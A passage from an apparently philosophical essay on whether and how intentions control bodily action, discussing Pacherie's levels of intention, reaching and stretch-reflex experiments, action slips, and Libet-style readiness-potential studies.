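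The theory also means that a reference state need not be a path, or even a single point, since any place along the bar will do. Brain recordings don't settle whether there is also a desired path. Activity in the primary motor cortex correlates with the direction and speed of the hand, but theoretical studies have shown that it could do so even if the neurons represented muscle activity or joint motion.

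A more radical proposal, predictive processing, does without separate inverse models and copied commands. The brain predicts what the person would see and feel if the hand were moving to the target, and the body moves to make the prediction true. This resembles Velleman's theory of intention, but the person need not believe the prediction, and the process need not involve a desire for self-understanding. Even supporters of predictive processing regard the evidence for it as incomplete.

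### Four places where an intention could enter

An intention could set r, set k, determine what counts as an error, or make the comparison. It might have one of these roles without the others.

The intention's most obvious role is to set r. Ruth's hand goes to the handle because she intends to open the door, and it would have gone to the bell if she had intended to ring. Mylopoulos and Pacherie discuss experiments in which people reach for a target without seeing their arm and watch its path on a screen that the experimenters have distorted. People who deliberately aim at a neighbouring target to compensate hit the right one at first. After a while their reaches drift off again, because an automatic process is adapting the movement to the place they are aiming at. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd thinks the intention to aim at the neighbouring target sets the location around which this process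 works.

If Shepherd is right, the intention supplies a reference state to a process that then defeats the intention's purpose, since the person never wanted to hit the neighbouring target. However, the experiments concern learning from one reach to the next, so they are only indirect evidence about corrections within a single reach.

An intention to move more carefully could affect k by giving accuracy more weight relative to effort in the cost formula. The person would move toward the same destination but correct more of the error at each step.

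An intention could also determine what counts as an error. Suppose the door has a bell just above the middle of the bar. A sideways knock to Ruth's hand matters if she intends to ring the bell, but not if she intends to push the bar. If she would correct her hand only when she intends to ring the bell, with everything else the same, her intention is guiding the movement, even if she never notices the knock.

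When Ruth reads the wrong name on a door and walks on, we would naturally say that she compares what she sees with what she intends. When her hand is knocked off course as she reaches for something and then returns, she does not seem to make the comparison herself. A mechanism makes it for her, and that mechanism may have no access to her reasons for reaching.

After brain damage, a person may be able to compare a movement with her intentions without that comparison leading to a correction. In the condition called anarchic hand, a patient's hand does things that she doesn't intend. Blakemore and colleagues cite a woman whose right hand had picked up a pencil and begun scribbling. She noticed this and complained that the hand would not do what she wanted, so she could compare its behaviour with her intentions even though they were not controlling it.

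Setting r takes more than Ruth's intention to touch the target, because that intention doesn't specify 34 cm. When the target jumps, her intention stays the same but the number changes, so some other process has to work out the new number. Pacherie describes the same problem on a larger scale. Someone intends to get rid of the armchair he inherited from his uncle, but he can't tell who used to own an armchair by looking at it. To act, he has to recognise it as the red armchair by the fireplace, and his movement system then needs its position and shape.

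### Pacherie's three levels

Pacherie therefore divides the control of action into three levels. The highest, which she calls the distal intention, represents the goal and main steps of the whole action, such as visiting a colleague by finding his office and going in. It is close to Bratman's future-directed intention but continues to help control the action after it begins. The middle level, the present-directed intention, represents the step the agent is carrying out here and now, such as opening this door by this handle. The lowest level, the motor intention, sets the details of the movement, such as the grip and the force.

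The levels work at different speeds. The middle level depends on conscious perception and thought, so it can do more when someone is moving furniture than when she is returning a tennis serve. The lowest level works on a time scale too short for conscious thought.

Pacherie suggests that each level has its own inverse and forward models. At the highest level, reasoning about means serves as an inverse model, and foreseeing consequences serves as a forward model. Her suggestion is plausible for prediction, which can help with both fast correction and slower planning. A tennis player who anticipates the ball's flight can use the forecast to compensate for the delay in seeing it and to choose between a forehand and a backhand. But Pacherie acknowledges that the representations and computations at the highest level are quite different from those that control a hand. The experiments on touch and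 eye movements therefore do little to support her account of that level.

When one level cannot correct an error, it passes control to the level above. If somebody jostles Ruth's arm, the lowest level brings her hand back. If she pulls the handle and the door stays shut, changing her grip won't help, so the middle level switches from pulling to pushing. If the door is locked, she has to change her plan at the highest level, perhaps by leaving a note or coming back tomorrow.

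Fourneret and Jeannerod's experiments, which Pacherie discusses, seem to show an error passing from the lowest level of control to a higher one. People drew a line towards a target with a stylus, seeing the line on a screen but not their hand. The experimenters tilted the line to one side, so people had to move their hand the other way to keep it straight. When the tilt was small, they did this without realising it, and reported that their hand had gone where the line went. Once the tilt exceeded about 14 degrees on average, they noticed a problem and began to correct it deliberately.

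Jeannerod and his colleagues think that people became aware of the gap between what they saw and what they felt. Pacherie suggests instead that the automatic system kept failing and sent up a signal that indicated only that something was wrong. People then discovered the error by comparing the line they saw with the line they had expected to see. On this view, the higher level took over without information about what the lower one had been doing. This fits another finding, that even after people had noticed the problem, they underestimated how far their hand had deviated or thought it had gone the opposite way.

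Some errors do not start at the lowest level of control. When Ruth walked up to the wrong office, her legs had carried her exactly where they were meant to go. If she had then opened the door smoothly, the lowest level would have had no failure to pass up. A higher level therefore needs to make some comparisons of its own and cannot rely only on errors passed up from below.

Pacherie also uses the levels to spell out what Frankfurt meant by guidance. An action in the minimal sense is a movement together with the motor intention that causes and guides it. An intentional action also has a present-directed intention guiding it. A walking spider could therefore act without acting intentionally, if it has something like motor intentions. The proposal also helps explain the case of John, who meant to kneel but collapsed. Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that in many such cases the intention causes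 the behaviour without a motor intention in between.

### A looser hierarchy

In their revised model, Mylopoulos and Pacherie follow Daniel Burnston in saying that an intention *biases* the level below it rather than determining exactly what happens there. An intention to pick up a cup makes a range of movements more likely but leaves open the type of grip, the force and the angle of approach. Perception and context help to select one movement from that range.

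They think attention is important here. Wayne Wu proposes that an intention directs attention to the right object, and the movement system then uses what attention picks out to prepare the movement. The revised model also adds motor schemas, which are stored outlines of familiar kinds of movement, between the middle and lowest levels. These schemas leave open details such as the distance to the target and the angle of the elbow.

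The revision also makes the lowest level less isolated from what a person knows. The earlier model relied on a theory that one visual system guides movement and another recognises objects, with little exchange between them. Later research found many connections between the two. In a study by McIntosh and Lashley, people picked up matchboxes of two familiar brands, one normally 25 per cent larger than the other. When the experimenters shrank the larger brand's box to the size of the smaller one, people still opened their hands wider for it, because their knowledge of the brand affected their grip.

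What people intend to do with an object also affects how they grip it. In both versions of the model, someone grasps a cup differently if she is going to drink from it than if she is going to turn it upside down. Her intention need not be about her fingers, but with a different intention she would have placed them differently.

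## Experiments on which corrections depend on what the agent intends

If Ruth's intention guides her hand, a different intention should lead to different corrections. Experimenters can test this by giving people different instructions about how to respond, then moving the target or pushing the arm mid-movement. Other experiments measure when people notice the disturbance. That is a separate question, because someone can make the correction she intended without noticing it, or notice a correction she was trying not to make.

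### Correcting before noticing

Castiello and colleagues (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, had people reach for an object that sometimes moved just as the hand set off. They had to correct the reach, and to call out "Tah!" as soon as they noticed the movement. When the object moved, the hand's acceleration peaked after 107 milliseconds, compared with 120 on ordinary trials, and the experimenters took this earlier peak as the start of the correction. The call came 420 milliseconds after the object moved, more than 300 milliseconds after the correction began.

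People who only had to call out, without reaching, took just as long, so reaching did not delay the call. But if someone noticed the change after 250 milliseconds and needed another 170 to say the word, she would have noticed only 143 milliseconds after she began to correct, instead of 313. Castiello and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the call signals awareness.

Goodale and colleagues had avoided this problem in 1986 by shifting a target several degrees during a rapid eye movement. People did not notice the shift, but their hands still went to the new position.

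Neither experiment shows that the intention played no part in controlling the movement. Castiello's participants intended from the start to grasp the object, and the correction helped them do it. They didn't need to know that the object had moved for that intention to guide their hands.

The same is true of the people who drew a line without seeing their hand. In the original experiment, reported in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects* (Fourneret and Jeannerod, 1998), the line deviated from the hand's real path by at most 10 degrees, less than people usually notice in such experiments. The participants intended to draw a line that looked straight, and their hands veered to one side to produce it.

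The size of error that people notice seems to depend on the task. In the tracking experiment reported in *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people couldn't tell a 20-degree rotation from none, although it changed their movements. They noticed a 60-degree rotation. When the experimenters removed the rotation halfway through a movement, only the larger one had an after-effect. Perhaps people were compensating for it deliberately and were slow to stop. But it was also three times as large, so its size may have caused the after-effect, rather than people's awareness of it.

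### Told to stop, but corrected anyway

Experimenters have to vary the intention to see what it contributes. Pisella and colleagues (2000) did this in *An 'automatic pilot' for the hand in human posterior parietal cortex* with four groups of six people. In the first experiment, people pointed at a small green dot on a touch screen, 22.5 cm above their starting point. On one trial in five, the dot jumped a little under 2 cm to the side just as the finger set off. When it jumped, one group had to follow it, while another had to stop at once and not touch the screen.

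Someone in the second group who failed to stop in time should have hit the dot's old position. But on 9 per cent of the trials with a jump, people in this group touched its new position. They realised their mistake after touching the screen and were very frustrated.

These mistakes occurred in movements that lasted between about 200 and 300 milliseconds. Ordinary lapses of attention would have affected slow and fast movements alike, so they don't explain the mistakes. In movements of 200 to 240 milliseconds, both groups corrected towards the new position equally often, despite their different instructions. Differences appeared from 240 milliseconds, and by about 300 the stop group could comply fully. The 9 per cent figure therefore understates the strength of the tendency between 200 and 300 milliseconds, because it also includes movements too fast for any correction and movements slow enough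 to stop.

In the second experiment, a green dot and a red dot appeared together, and people had to point at the green one. Sometimes the colours swapped just as the finger set off. People told to stop when this happened never redirected their finger to the green dot's new position. But there was apparently no fast correction for them to suppress, because people told to follow the green dot could do so only with slower movements. The result therefore doesn't show that intentions have more power over responses to colour. In 2006, Cressman and colleagues also reported finding no automatic pilot for aiming based on colour.

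The people in the colour experiment intended to touch *the green one*, and this determined where they first aimed. When the green dot changed places, the fast process did not redirect the hand, because it responds to changes in a target's position, not to which target is green. People could still use their description of the goal to redirect the hand, but only more slowly.

A patient known as I.G. also helps distinguish the fast process from deliberate correction. A stroke had damaged her posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, on both sides. She could see the dot jump and could stop her hand about as quickly as other people, but she made none of the forbidden corrections. When she had to follow the dot, she nearly always did so slowly. The other participants found it easier to redirect the hand than to stop it, but I.G. told Pisella and colleagues that she found stopping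 easier, because she had to work out which way the dot had gone before she could redirect her hand.

I.G. was only one patient, but the thesis *Automatic pilot* later tested people with her condition, optic ataxia, in which damage to this part of the brain makes visually guided reaching inaccurate. It also concluded that their difficulty with fast corrections is not simply part of their general inaccuracy.

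### Ignoring the jump

People told to stop when the target jumps have to watch for the jump, and this may make the hand more likely to follow it. Cameron, Cressman and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive constraint on the 'automatic pilot' for the hand*, therefore compared three instructions: to follow the target if it jumped, to stop, or to ignore the jump and continue to the original position. The hand deviated less towards the new position when people were trying to ignore the jump than when they were told to follow it or to stop. The experimenters concluded that the response depends on whether the jump is relevant to the task. If so, Pisella's participants made some of their unwanted corrections because they were watching for the signal to stop.

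Striemer, Yukovsky and Goodale (2010), in *Can intention override the "automatic pilot"?*, found that people trying to ignore the target's jump made fewer corrections, but still a significant number. They recorded only where the finger landed, so they would have missed cases in which the hand began to follow the target and then turned back. Earlier studies had found such deviations even on trials where people managed to stop.

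People in Striemer's experiment also made fewer corrections when they did the ignoring task before the following task. Corrections evidently depend on what someone has just been doing as well as on what she intends. *Can you learn not to respond to irrelevant motion* (2025) found that people did not correct fully for target jumps in some conditions, although they had enough time, most likely because seeing the background move on the previous trial had reduced the gain. That reduction need not have been intentional. To isolate the effect of an intention, an experimenter therefore has to keep people's recent experience the same.

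Resisting a correction also takes mental effort. McIntosh, Mulroue and Brockmole, in *How automatic is the hand's automatic pilot?*, gave people a demanding listening task while they reached. The task made them worse at suppressing corrections when they were supposed to ignore the target's jump, but it did not affect how often they corrected when they were supposed to stop. According to the thesis *Automatic pilot*, the load also left people just as able to increase their corrections when they were trying to follow the target. This suggests that the hand follows a moving target by default and that people need executive functions to prevent it.

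That would support Buehler's proposal that an agent guides something when her central executive system is involved, at least for the act of resisting. A conference abstract by Striemer and Otte (2024), *"Automatic" online corrections during a reaching task*, provides some further evidence. They tested 80 adults, and those who made more unintended corrections also scored worse on questionnaires about attention, everyday lapses and executive function. But their corrections were not related to their errors in a task where they had to respond to every number except 3, which also requires holding back a response. The questionnaires may have measured something other than the ability to suppress a movement.

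### Moving the other way

Day and Lyon (2000) set people a harder task. On a third of trials, the target moved 10 cm to the left or right during the reach, and people had to move their finger as quickly as possible in either the same or the opposite direction. The experimenters observed two kinds of response. The later kind, which began more than 160 milliseconds after the target moved, went in whichever direction people intended.

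The earlier kind of correction began after 125 to 160 milliseconds. It went towards the target even when people were trying to move the opposite way, though their intention affected how often it occurred and how large it was. In terms of the rule for correcting a reach, the intention could change the gain but not make it negative.

Day and Lyon suggested that two separate pathways may produce the early and late responses, or that a single mechanism may produce both under the control of a higher process of attention. If the second explanation is right, there is less reason to attribute the early response to an independent mechanism, because the process that an intention can later redirect is already acting when the early response occurs.

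An experiment by Franklin and Wolpert found even less influence of intention. According to the review *Towards a Unified Neural Mechanism for Reactive Adaptive Behaviour*, a cursor showing the position of each person's hand jumped 1.5 cm to one side and returned less than a quarter of a second later. A corrective response appeared in the muscles after about 100 milliseconds. The response was identical even when people were trying to move in the direction of the jump, opposite to the correction. The intended movement began only afterwards.

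Some responses this fast do seem to depend on intention. Contemori (2023) measured the muscle responses that begin about 90 milliseconds after a person sees a target. These responses varied appropriately with the target's distance. When people had to aim beyond the target or short of it, the responses were generally weaker or absent. Intending to reach somewhere other than the target apparently let people hold back a response that would have taken the hand to the wrong place.

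### Pushes and pulls on the arm

Some of the fastest effects of an intention appear when experimenters push or pull the arm itself. When this stretches a muscle, the muscle contracts in stages. According to *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions*, the first response begins after about 20 milliseconds and needs only the spinal cord and the nerves of the limb. A second begins after 50 to 60 milliseconds and seems to involve the brain's motor cortex. The fastest voluntary responses take 90 to 100 milliseconds.

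In 1956 P. H. Hammond reported that instructions given beforehand could change a response that seemed to be involuntary. Later experiments of this kind usually instruct participants to resist a push or to let it happen. *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations* describes a study in which Evarts and Tanji trained monkeys to push or pull a handle when it jolted. A signal before each jolt indicated which to do. Neurons in the motor cortex first responded about 20 milliseconds after the jolt, and this response hardly depended on the signal. From about 40 milliseconds, the neurons' response did depend on the signal, which was early enough to explain the differences in the arm muscles that appeared after about 70 milliseconds.

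Giving someone a target can affect her corrections in much the same way as telling her to resist or let go. Pruszynski, Scott and colleagues showed people a target about two seconds before a machine pushed their hand, and people's rapid responses changed to suit the target's position. There is little reason to oppose a push that carries the hand into the target, but there is reason to oppose one that carries it out. Someone told to resist may likewise have the goal of keeping her hand where it is. If so, her intention has changed the reference state as well as, or instead of, the gain, even though the instruction seems to be about how strongly to correct.

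Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou (2025), in *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses*, looked at how long this preparation takes. They analysed data from 16 people who held a robotic handle with their hand out of sight. One of two targets lit up, each 9 cm from the hand and in opposite directions. Between 250 and 500 milliseconds later, the robot pushed the hand 3.5 cm towards one of them. If the push was towards the lit target, the hand still had 5.5 cm to go. If the push was away from it, the hand had to come back 12.5 cm. The muscle that the push stretched needed to lengthen further in the first case and to contract in the second.

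The second-stage response already differed between these cases when people had 250 milliseconds to prepare. The first-stage response also differed when they had longer, 300 milliseconds for a muscle at the back of the shoulder and 350 for the chest muscle. *Assistive Loading Promotes Goal-Directed Tuning of Stretch Reflex Gains* had found a similar effect, mainly in muscles that were not already bearing a load. These results are evidence against the view that the earliest response is fixed regardless of what the person is planning.

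The adjustment may begin in the muscle itself. *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation* reports that planning a reach changes the sensitivity of muscle spindles, the sensors that detect stretching. The person intends to move her hand to a target and presumably has no intention about her spindles, but planning the reach changes how her arm will respond to a later push.

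The experiments on pushes and on visual jumps may involve much of the same machinery in the brain. Cross, Cook and Scott (2024), in *Rapid Online Corrections for Proprioceptive and Visual Perturbations Recruit Similar Circuits*, disturbed the reaches of two monkeys by moving the target, moving the cursor that represented the hand, or pushing the arm. All three led to corrections that used similar circuits in the motor cortex. It therefore makes sense to set the results side by side:

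| Disturbance | Time of response | Effect of the instruction or plan | Where intention enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push on the arm | From about 25 ms | Depends on the planned reach, given enough preparation | Strength of correction |
| Push on the arm | From about 50 ms | Differs between resisting and letting go, and with the target's position | Goal, strength or both |
| Cursor jumps | From about 100 ms | Unchanged by trying to move the other way | None found |
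| Target jumps | 125–160 ms | Changes in size and frequency, but not in direction | Strength of correction |
| Target jumps | After 160 ms | Goes in the intended direction | Goal |
| Target jumps, and the person must stop | Movements lasting 240 ms or more | People increasingly manage to stop | Override |

An intention can affect a response to a push within 50 milliseconds but leave a response to a jumping cursor unchanged at 100 milliseconds, so speed alone does not explain which corrections depend on intention. Having time to prepare for the push does not fully explain the difference either, because people also knew in advance that they would have to move against the cursor correction.

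A better explanation may be that the fast processes can use only certain kinds of information from an intention, including the position of a target and, to some extent, how much an error matters. The intention to reach a target on the left changes the response to a push without requiring a new kind of correction, since these processes already bring the hand closer to its target. Moving away from a target would require them to do the reverse. The colour experiment also fits this explanation, because "green" would first have to be translated into a position. The explanation is speculative, since these experiments differ in many other ways, but it would account for why intentions strongly affect some fast responses and have so little effect on others.

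It is also unclear whether the word "voluntary" applies to such responses. In Prochazka and colleagues (2000), five authors distinguished reflexes from voluntary behaviour in five different ways. Some connected voluntary behaviour with consciousness and the ability to suppress it. Others treated all behaviour as an interaction between sensing and moving, and based the distinction on how complex that interaction is. The response 50 milliseconds after a push does not fit easily into any simple division, because it comes too early to result from a new decision but depends on one made before the push.

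### Two intentions at once

Most of these experiments use the instructions people were given as a proxy for what they intended. The people in Pisella's stop group had at least two intentions: to touch the green dot, and to stop if it jumped. Following the dot to its new position went against the second intention but fit the first. So the forbidden corrections may show that an intention already guiding the hand can keep guiding it for a moment after a second intention should have stopped the movement. They do not show that the corrections were independent of everything the person intended.

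This also suggests another reading of Cameron's result. Someone told to ignore the jump intends to touch the place where the target first appeared, not to touch the target wherever it goes. Her hand may follow the target less because she has this different goal, rather than because she is overriding a correction. The corrections that remain are the best evidence of a process that can act without the person's intention, since nothing she was trying to do required them. But people who had just practised following the target may have slipped back into that task.

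An instruction is also weak evidence of an intention if the person understands it but does not act on it. In a preliminary experiment, Pisella and colleagues tested a woman with damage to her frontal lobe. She followed the dot every time it jumped, although she could still repeat the instruction to stop throughout the experiment. Perhaps she intended to stop but could not, or perhaps she remembered the instruction without ever forming the intention. The frustration of the healthy participants makes it much clearer that they had been trying to do something other than follow the dot.

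Researchers can also infer what people intend from how they move, without relying on instructions or reports. *I Meant to Do That* did this with eight people whose hands met a sudden force as they reached for a target. From each hand's path and the disturbing force, the researchers calculated the path the person had been trying to follow. It stayed straight for more than 120 milliseconds, even as the force pushed the hand far off course. Afterwards the calculated path changed in five people but not in the other three. However, this method recovers a motor representation, and someone's intended path could change while she still intended to reach the same target.

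Many of these movements last less than half a second, so a delay of 100 milliseconds can determine whether someone succeeds in stopping. Ruth's hand might also start to follow a door handle that moved unexpectedly, but she would have time to pull it back before opening the door. None of the experiments gave people a reason to look for another way in.

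## Whether the intention itself does the controlling

In several of the experiments on reaching and pushing, a change in what people intended changed how their hands responded to a disturbance. But the intention may only have supplied a goal, while other processes did all the comparing and correcting. Pacherie, however, counts monitoring and control processes as part of the intention, which she describes as a mental state that represents a goal and helps to achieve it by guiding and controlling behaviour. On this view, Ruth's intention to visit her colleague includes both a representation of being in his office and the processes that check her progress and correct her errors.

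If everything that corrects Ruth's behaviour counts as part of her intention, then her intention corrects her behaviour merely by definition. But Pacherie leaves many corrections to automatic processes and specifies two situations in which those processes are not enough: when the disturbance is too large for them, and when different levels of control represent the goal differently, as they did when the red and green dots swapped places.

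Most actions run into neither problem. As with Frankfurt's coasting driver, Pacherie still counts them as under intentional control if the person would have corrected them intentionally had automatic correction failed. The pointing experiments suggest that whether an act meets this condition depends on how long it lasts. A reach of 250 milliseconds may be over before any deliberate correction can begin. But if the finger misses, the person will notice and point again. Pacherie's standard therefore counts the longer act of touching the dot as under intentional control, but not the short reach.

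In *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions*, Pacherie distinguishes what intentions do from why people have them. These can differ, just as noses hold up spectacles but people don't have noses for that reason. Most objections to her thesis concern what intentions do.

### How an intention reaches the hand

When Ruth opens the door, a motor representation specifies how her fingers close and how hard her arm pulls. This representation might do all the controlling once the movement starts, leaving nothing for her intention to do. In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia agree that motor representations help to explain what an action is for, but argue that people would act less effectively if their intentions and motor representations worked entirely independently. According to *The Interface Problem*, the two could conflict. For example, Ruth might intend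 to open the door while her motor representation specified ringing the bell.

It is hard to explain how intentions and motor representations stay coordinated, because they seem to have different formats. An intention is like a thought and can be used in reasoning. Ruth intends to go in and believes that the door opens inwards, so she can conclude that she should push. A motor representation has a format suited to moving limbs and apparently cannot serve as a premise. The two can still pick out the same action, as a written address and a pin on a map can pick out the same house.

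In *Twin Interface Problems*, Butterfill asks how the outcomes the two states specify ever match, except by accident. Two outcomes match if, in the circumstances, one would normally cause or make up at least part of the other. By this definition, Ruth's first pull did not match her intention, since pulling that door would not open it. But the fault lay in her belief about the door, not in the connection between her intention and her hand.

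*The Problem of Causal Deviance* (2025) reviews four solutions. Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that an intention can refer to an action by way of a motor representation, much as someone watching a dancer might think "I'll do *that*", where the step itself fixes what she means by "that". The intention needs no translation, because the motor representation supplies part of its content. But this leaves a large part of the problem unsolved, because something still has to select the right motor representation.

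Mylopoulos and Pacherie try to explain the selection. According to *Oops! I Did it Again* (Mylopoulos 2021), they propose that people have special concepts of actions, acquired mainly by performing those actions. Someone who cannot do a cartwheel lacks this kind of concept, even if she has watched hundreds of cartwheels and knows what one is. When an intention includes such a concept, the concept points to the place in long-term memory that holds the matching motor schema.

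The other two solutions reduce the gap between the formats. Shepherd gives an intention both thought-like and motor content. Ferretti and Caiani argue that the action concepts in an intention are already in motor format, so there is nothing to translate. *The skill of translating thought into action* criticises all four proposals for staying too close to the puzzle posed by Butterfill and Sinigaglia, who dismiss translation from the start. This seems fair. People who hear "a bit further to the left" can usually move their hands accordingly, so they must have some way of getting from words to movements.

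How much the intention controls the action depends partly on which solution is right. If the intention only points to a schema, the schema and perception may handle the rest of the control until something goes wrong. If it has motor content of its own, it may specify some of the movement directly. Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, holds that an intention continues to sustain and guide an action while motor representations also help control it.

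In either case, the motor representation cannot be the only thing controlling Ruth's visit. It specified only the pull, which went as it should, so something else had to register that the door was still shut.

### Whether there is a separate intention for the present

Pacherie's thesis might also fail because present-directed intentions do not exist. Brozzo argues that the notion is either superfluous or ambiguous. It looks superfluous if we compare intentions with desires. Someone who wants to keep an appointment and believes it is at three will set off when the time comes. Nobody supposes that she also needs an "executive desire" to get her moving, so Brozzo sees no need for an additional intention either.

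The term "present-directed intention" is ambiguous because philosophers use it for an intention formed just before acting, for one with very detailed content, and for one that moves the body. An intention can have one of these features without another. Suppose a Channel swimmer meets an obstacle, intends to swim around it, and then intends to do so by breaststroke. The intention to swim around it is more detailed than the original plan but less detailed than the intention to use breaststroke, so we cannot tell from its level of detail whether it is present-directed. An intention about a particular object need not be present-directed either, since someone can intend to drink *that* cup of tea once she has finished a long piece of work.

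Brozzo allows that a person can have several intentions at once. One person intends to go to a concert and also intends to go by horse-drawn carriage. Another intends to go by carriage or not at all. Both set out in the same way, but if the carriage broke down, the first would presumably look for a bus and the second would go home, because their intentions allow different corrections.

Brozzo's argument therefore counts against dividing intentions into kinds, but not against the claim that intentions control action, since she accepts that they start and sustain actions.

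A more radical objection is that no state of intending exists during an action. Levy defends this view in *Disjunctivism about Intending* by analogy with disjunctivism about perception, which denies that someone who sees a lemon and someone who hallucinates one have the same kind of experience. Levy similarly holds that a person who acts with the intention of making a fire is either making one intentionally or making a botched attempt, such as by gathering wood that is too damp. He denies that the two cases share a state of intending. In his view, we understand the botched attempt by what it lacks, much as we understand a broken clock by reference to a working one.

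People who fail without realising it, like William James's patients, seem to be a problem for Levy, because a blindfolded woman who tries to raise a paralysed arm seems to be in the same mental state as someone whose arm goes up. Levy replies that we should classify intentions by what they do rather than how they feel. Someone whose action is going wrong usually tries again, changes her method or gives up, while someone who is succeeding does none of these. The blindfolded woman is an exception because she cannot notice her failure, and Levy thinks she is too unusual to tell us much about other cases.

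One could answer that a single state disposes people to do all these things, and that circumstances determine which they do. This seems to describe Ruth better. She was presumably ready to try something else before she found that the door would not open. If her pull had worked, she would have been just as ready but would not have shown it. Levy treats the correction as a difference between success and failure, but the readiness to correct can be present in both.

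Levy responds that his view sometimes gives better explanations. Suppose a chief executive is interviewing job candidates. Levy thinks "she is expanding the business" explains this better than "she intends to expand it", because she is more likely to hold interviews if the expansion is under way. If it had stalled, she might still intend to expand but hesitate to hire. Adding to the second explanation that the business is expanding does not help, because her intention might have led to the expansion by provoking a hostile takeover.

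But something can make an event more likely without explaining it. If the executive had booked an interview room for the morning, interviews would be even more likely, though the booking would not explain why she wants new staff. Her intention also helps explain what she does before anyone knows whether the expansion will succeed.

Bratman's case of the unexpected ball, which Levy takes up, is more awkward for Pacherie. If reaching for the ball would not work, the catcher typically won't look for another way, and she is not aware of the processes that guide her arm. Bratman suggested that she might be following a standing policy of protecting herself from flying objects. Levy points out that she could not have had such a policy the first time she caught one.

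By Pacherie's standard, this catch is not under intentional control, because the catcher would not have made any intentional correction. Pacherie could accept it as an action only in the minimal sense that covers the spider's walk. Levy would disagree, because he thinks the catch is plainly intentional. But they would not disagree about every quick catch. A cricketer waiting in the outfield would run back if the ball went over her head, so her catch meets Pacherie's condition.

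### Habits, skills and slips

People sometimes unwrap a piece of gum, throw the gum away and put the wrapper in their mouths. They drive past the shop where they meant to stop, or take out their own keys at a friend's front door. Such slips suggest that habit can control behaviour without the intention, or even against it.

A slip is a failure to carry out a present-directed intention correctly during a familiar routine, usually because the person was not paying proper attention. Mylopoulos distinguishes slips from several other ways of failing to do what one intended. Someone who means to take out the rubbish after dinner but settles on the couch with a book may have changed her mind, in which case she is acting on her present-directed intention. Someone lost in thought when the traffic light turns green has failed to act on her intention, but she has not carried it out incorrectly. A novice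 gymnast who attempts her first cartwheel and ends up in a handstand has carried out her intention incorrectly, but cartwheels are not yet routine for her.

Santiago Amaya argues that slips are counterexamples to the view that beliefs, desires and intentions guide all intentional action. In his view, habits come between the intention and the behaviour, and they are also ways of acting for reasons. Someone who pours orange juice on her cereal has intentionally reached for a carton, opened it and poured. Mylopoulos replies that her intention still affected all of this. She poured something into the bowl because she intended to. The person with the gum would likewise have moved differently if he had intended to offer it to a friend.

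Mylopoulos explains what went wrong in terms of motor schemas and two kinds of attention. Selective attention picks out the object to act on, and sustained attention keeps the right schema active.

| Slip | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Pouring juice on cereal instead of milk | Selective attention picks out the wrong carton, perhaps because the two look alike |
| Omission | Leaving a shop without the change | Sustained attention lapses, and the person skips a step |
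| Repetition | Putting sugar in coffee twice | Sustained attention lapses, and the person loses her place |
| Habit intrusion | Going to the sink to wash a dish and washing one's hands | Sustained attention lapses, and a more familiar schema takes over |

Habit intrusions make up as many as 40 per cent of slips in some diary studies. They might occur because people fail to suppress the habit or because they stop attending to the task. Manly and colleagues tested this with the task in which people press a key for every digit except 3. People who reported more everyday slips usually did worse. But when the experimenters made the task require less sustained attention, for instance by shortening the gaps between digits, these people did about as well as the rest. They still had to hold back at each 3, so their earlier errors probably came from lapses of attention. This may also be why Striemer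 and Otte found no relation between errors on the same task and unwanted corrections of a reach.

Slips show that an intention can fail to control part of what someone does. But when someone pours juice on her cereal, it is a mistake only because she intended to pour milk. If she had wanted to try cereal with juice, she could have made the same movement without error. Her intention therefore sets the standard for what she does, even when it fails to control her movement.

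An intention can set a standard for an action without controlling it, just as a recipe sets a standard for a cake without baking it. But when the woman sees the juice, she will normally stop pouring and perhaps start again with a clean bowl. By contrast, the person who settled on the couch because she changed her mind does not get up when she remembers the rubbish. This difference suggests that the woman's intention to have milk was still available to correct her action, although the correction came late.

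Skilled routines are a different challenge, because people can complete them without forming an intention for each step. Someone tying her shoelaces needs only the intention to tie them, and a stored schema supplies the steps and their order. Deliberately attending to the steps can even make performance worse. Some expert golfers get the "yips", where their wrists jerk during an easy putt. One influential explanation is that anxiety leads them to attend to movements that normally run automatically.

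Pacherie can accept all this, since she requires only that the person would intentionally correct the routine if it failed. If a lace snaps, the person will stop and look for another. But we then have to specify the kind of failure. The driver who forgets the shop would brake for a dog and follow a diversion, so most of his driving meets Pacherie's condition. If he was too lost in thought to notice he was passing the shop, whether he stopped there was not under intentional control, although he still intended to stop.

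### Whether conscious intentions come too late

The best-known evidence against a role for conscious intentions comes from Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s. People flexed a wrist whenever they liked and used a dot moving around a clock to note when they first felt the urge, while Libet recorded electrical activity from their scalps. According to Pacherie, people reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. But the readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity that precedes movement, began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles did. Libet concluded that the brain had started the movement about 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of intending it.

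The readiness potential is too faint to see in a single trial, so researchers have to average many recordings. Libet aligned his recordings to the moment of movement and looked at the activity before it. This meant he could not tell whether the same activity also occurred when no movement followed.

In 2012 Schurger and colleagues proposed that the gradual rise in brain activity before a movement could come from averaging. In their model, activity in the brain's movement areas fluctuates at random, and a movement begins when it crosses a threshold. Libet had told people to move for no particular reason, so they only had to let the activity drift near the threshold and wait for a fluctuation to carry it across. Averaging backwards from the crossings would then produce a gradual rise even if nothing had been building up. Similarly, averaging the daily temperatures before each record high would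 produce an upward slope even if the weather had been changing at random.

Schurger and colleagues tested this by interrupting people while they waited and telling them to move at once. If preparation builds up throughout the wait, people should respond faster towards the end. If the activity only fluctuates, fast and slow responses should be spread evenly across the wait, which is what they found. The decision to move may therefore come with the threshold crossing, well after the readiness potential begins. Pacherie concludes that the decision could coincide with the conscious urge, although Schurger and colleagues take no position on this. They also deny that the crossing is *the* cause of the movement, which depends on many factors.

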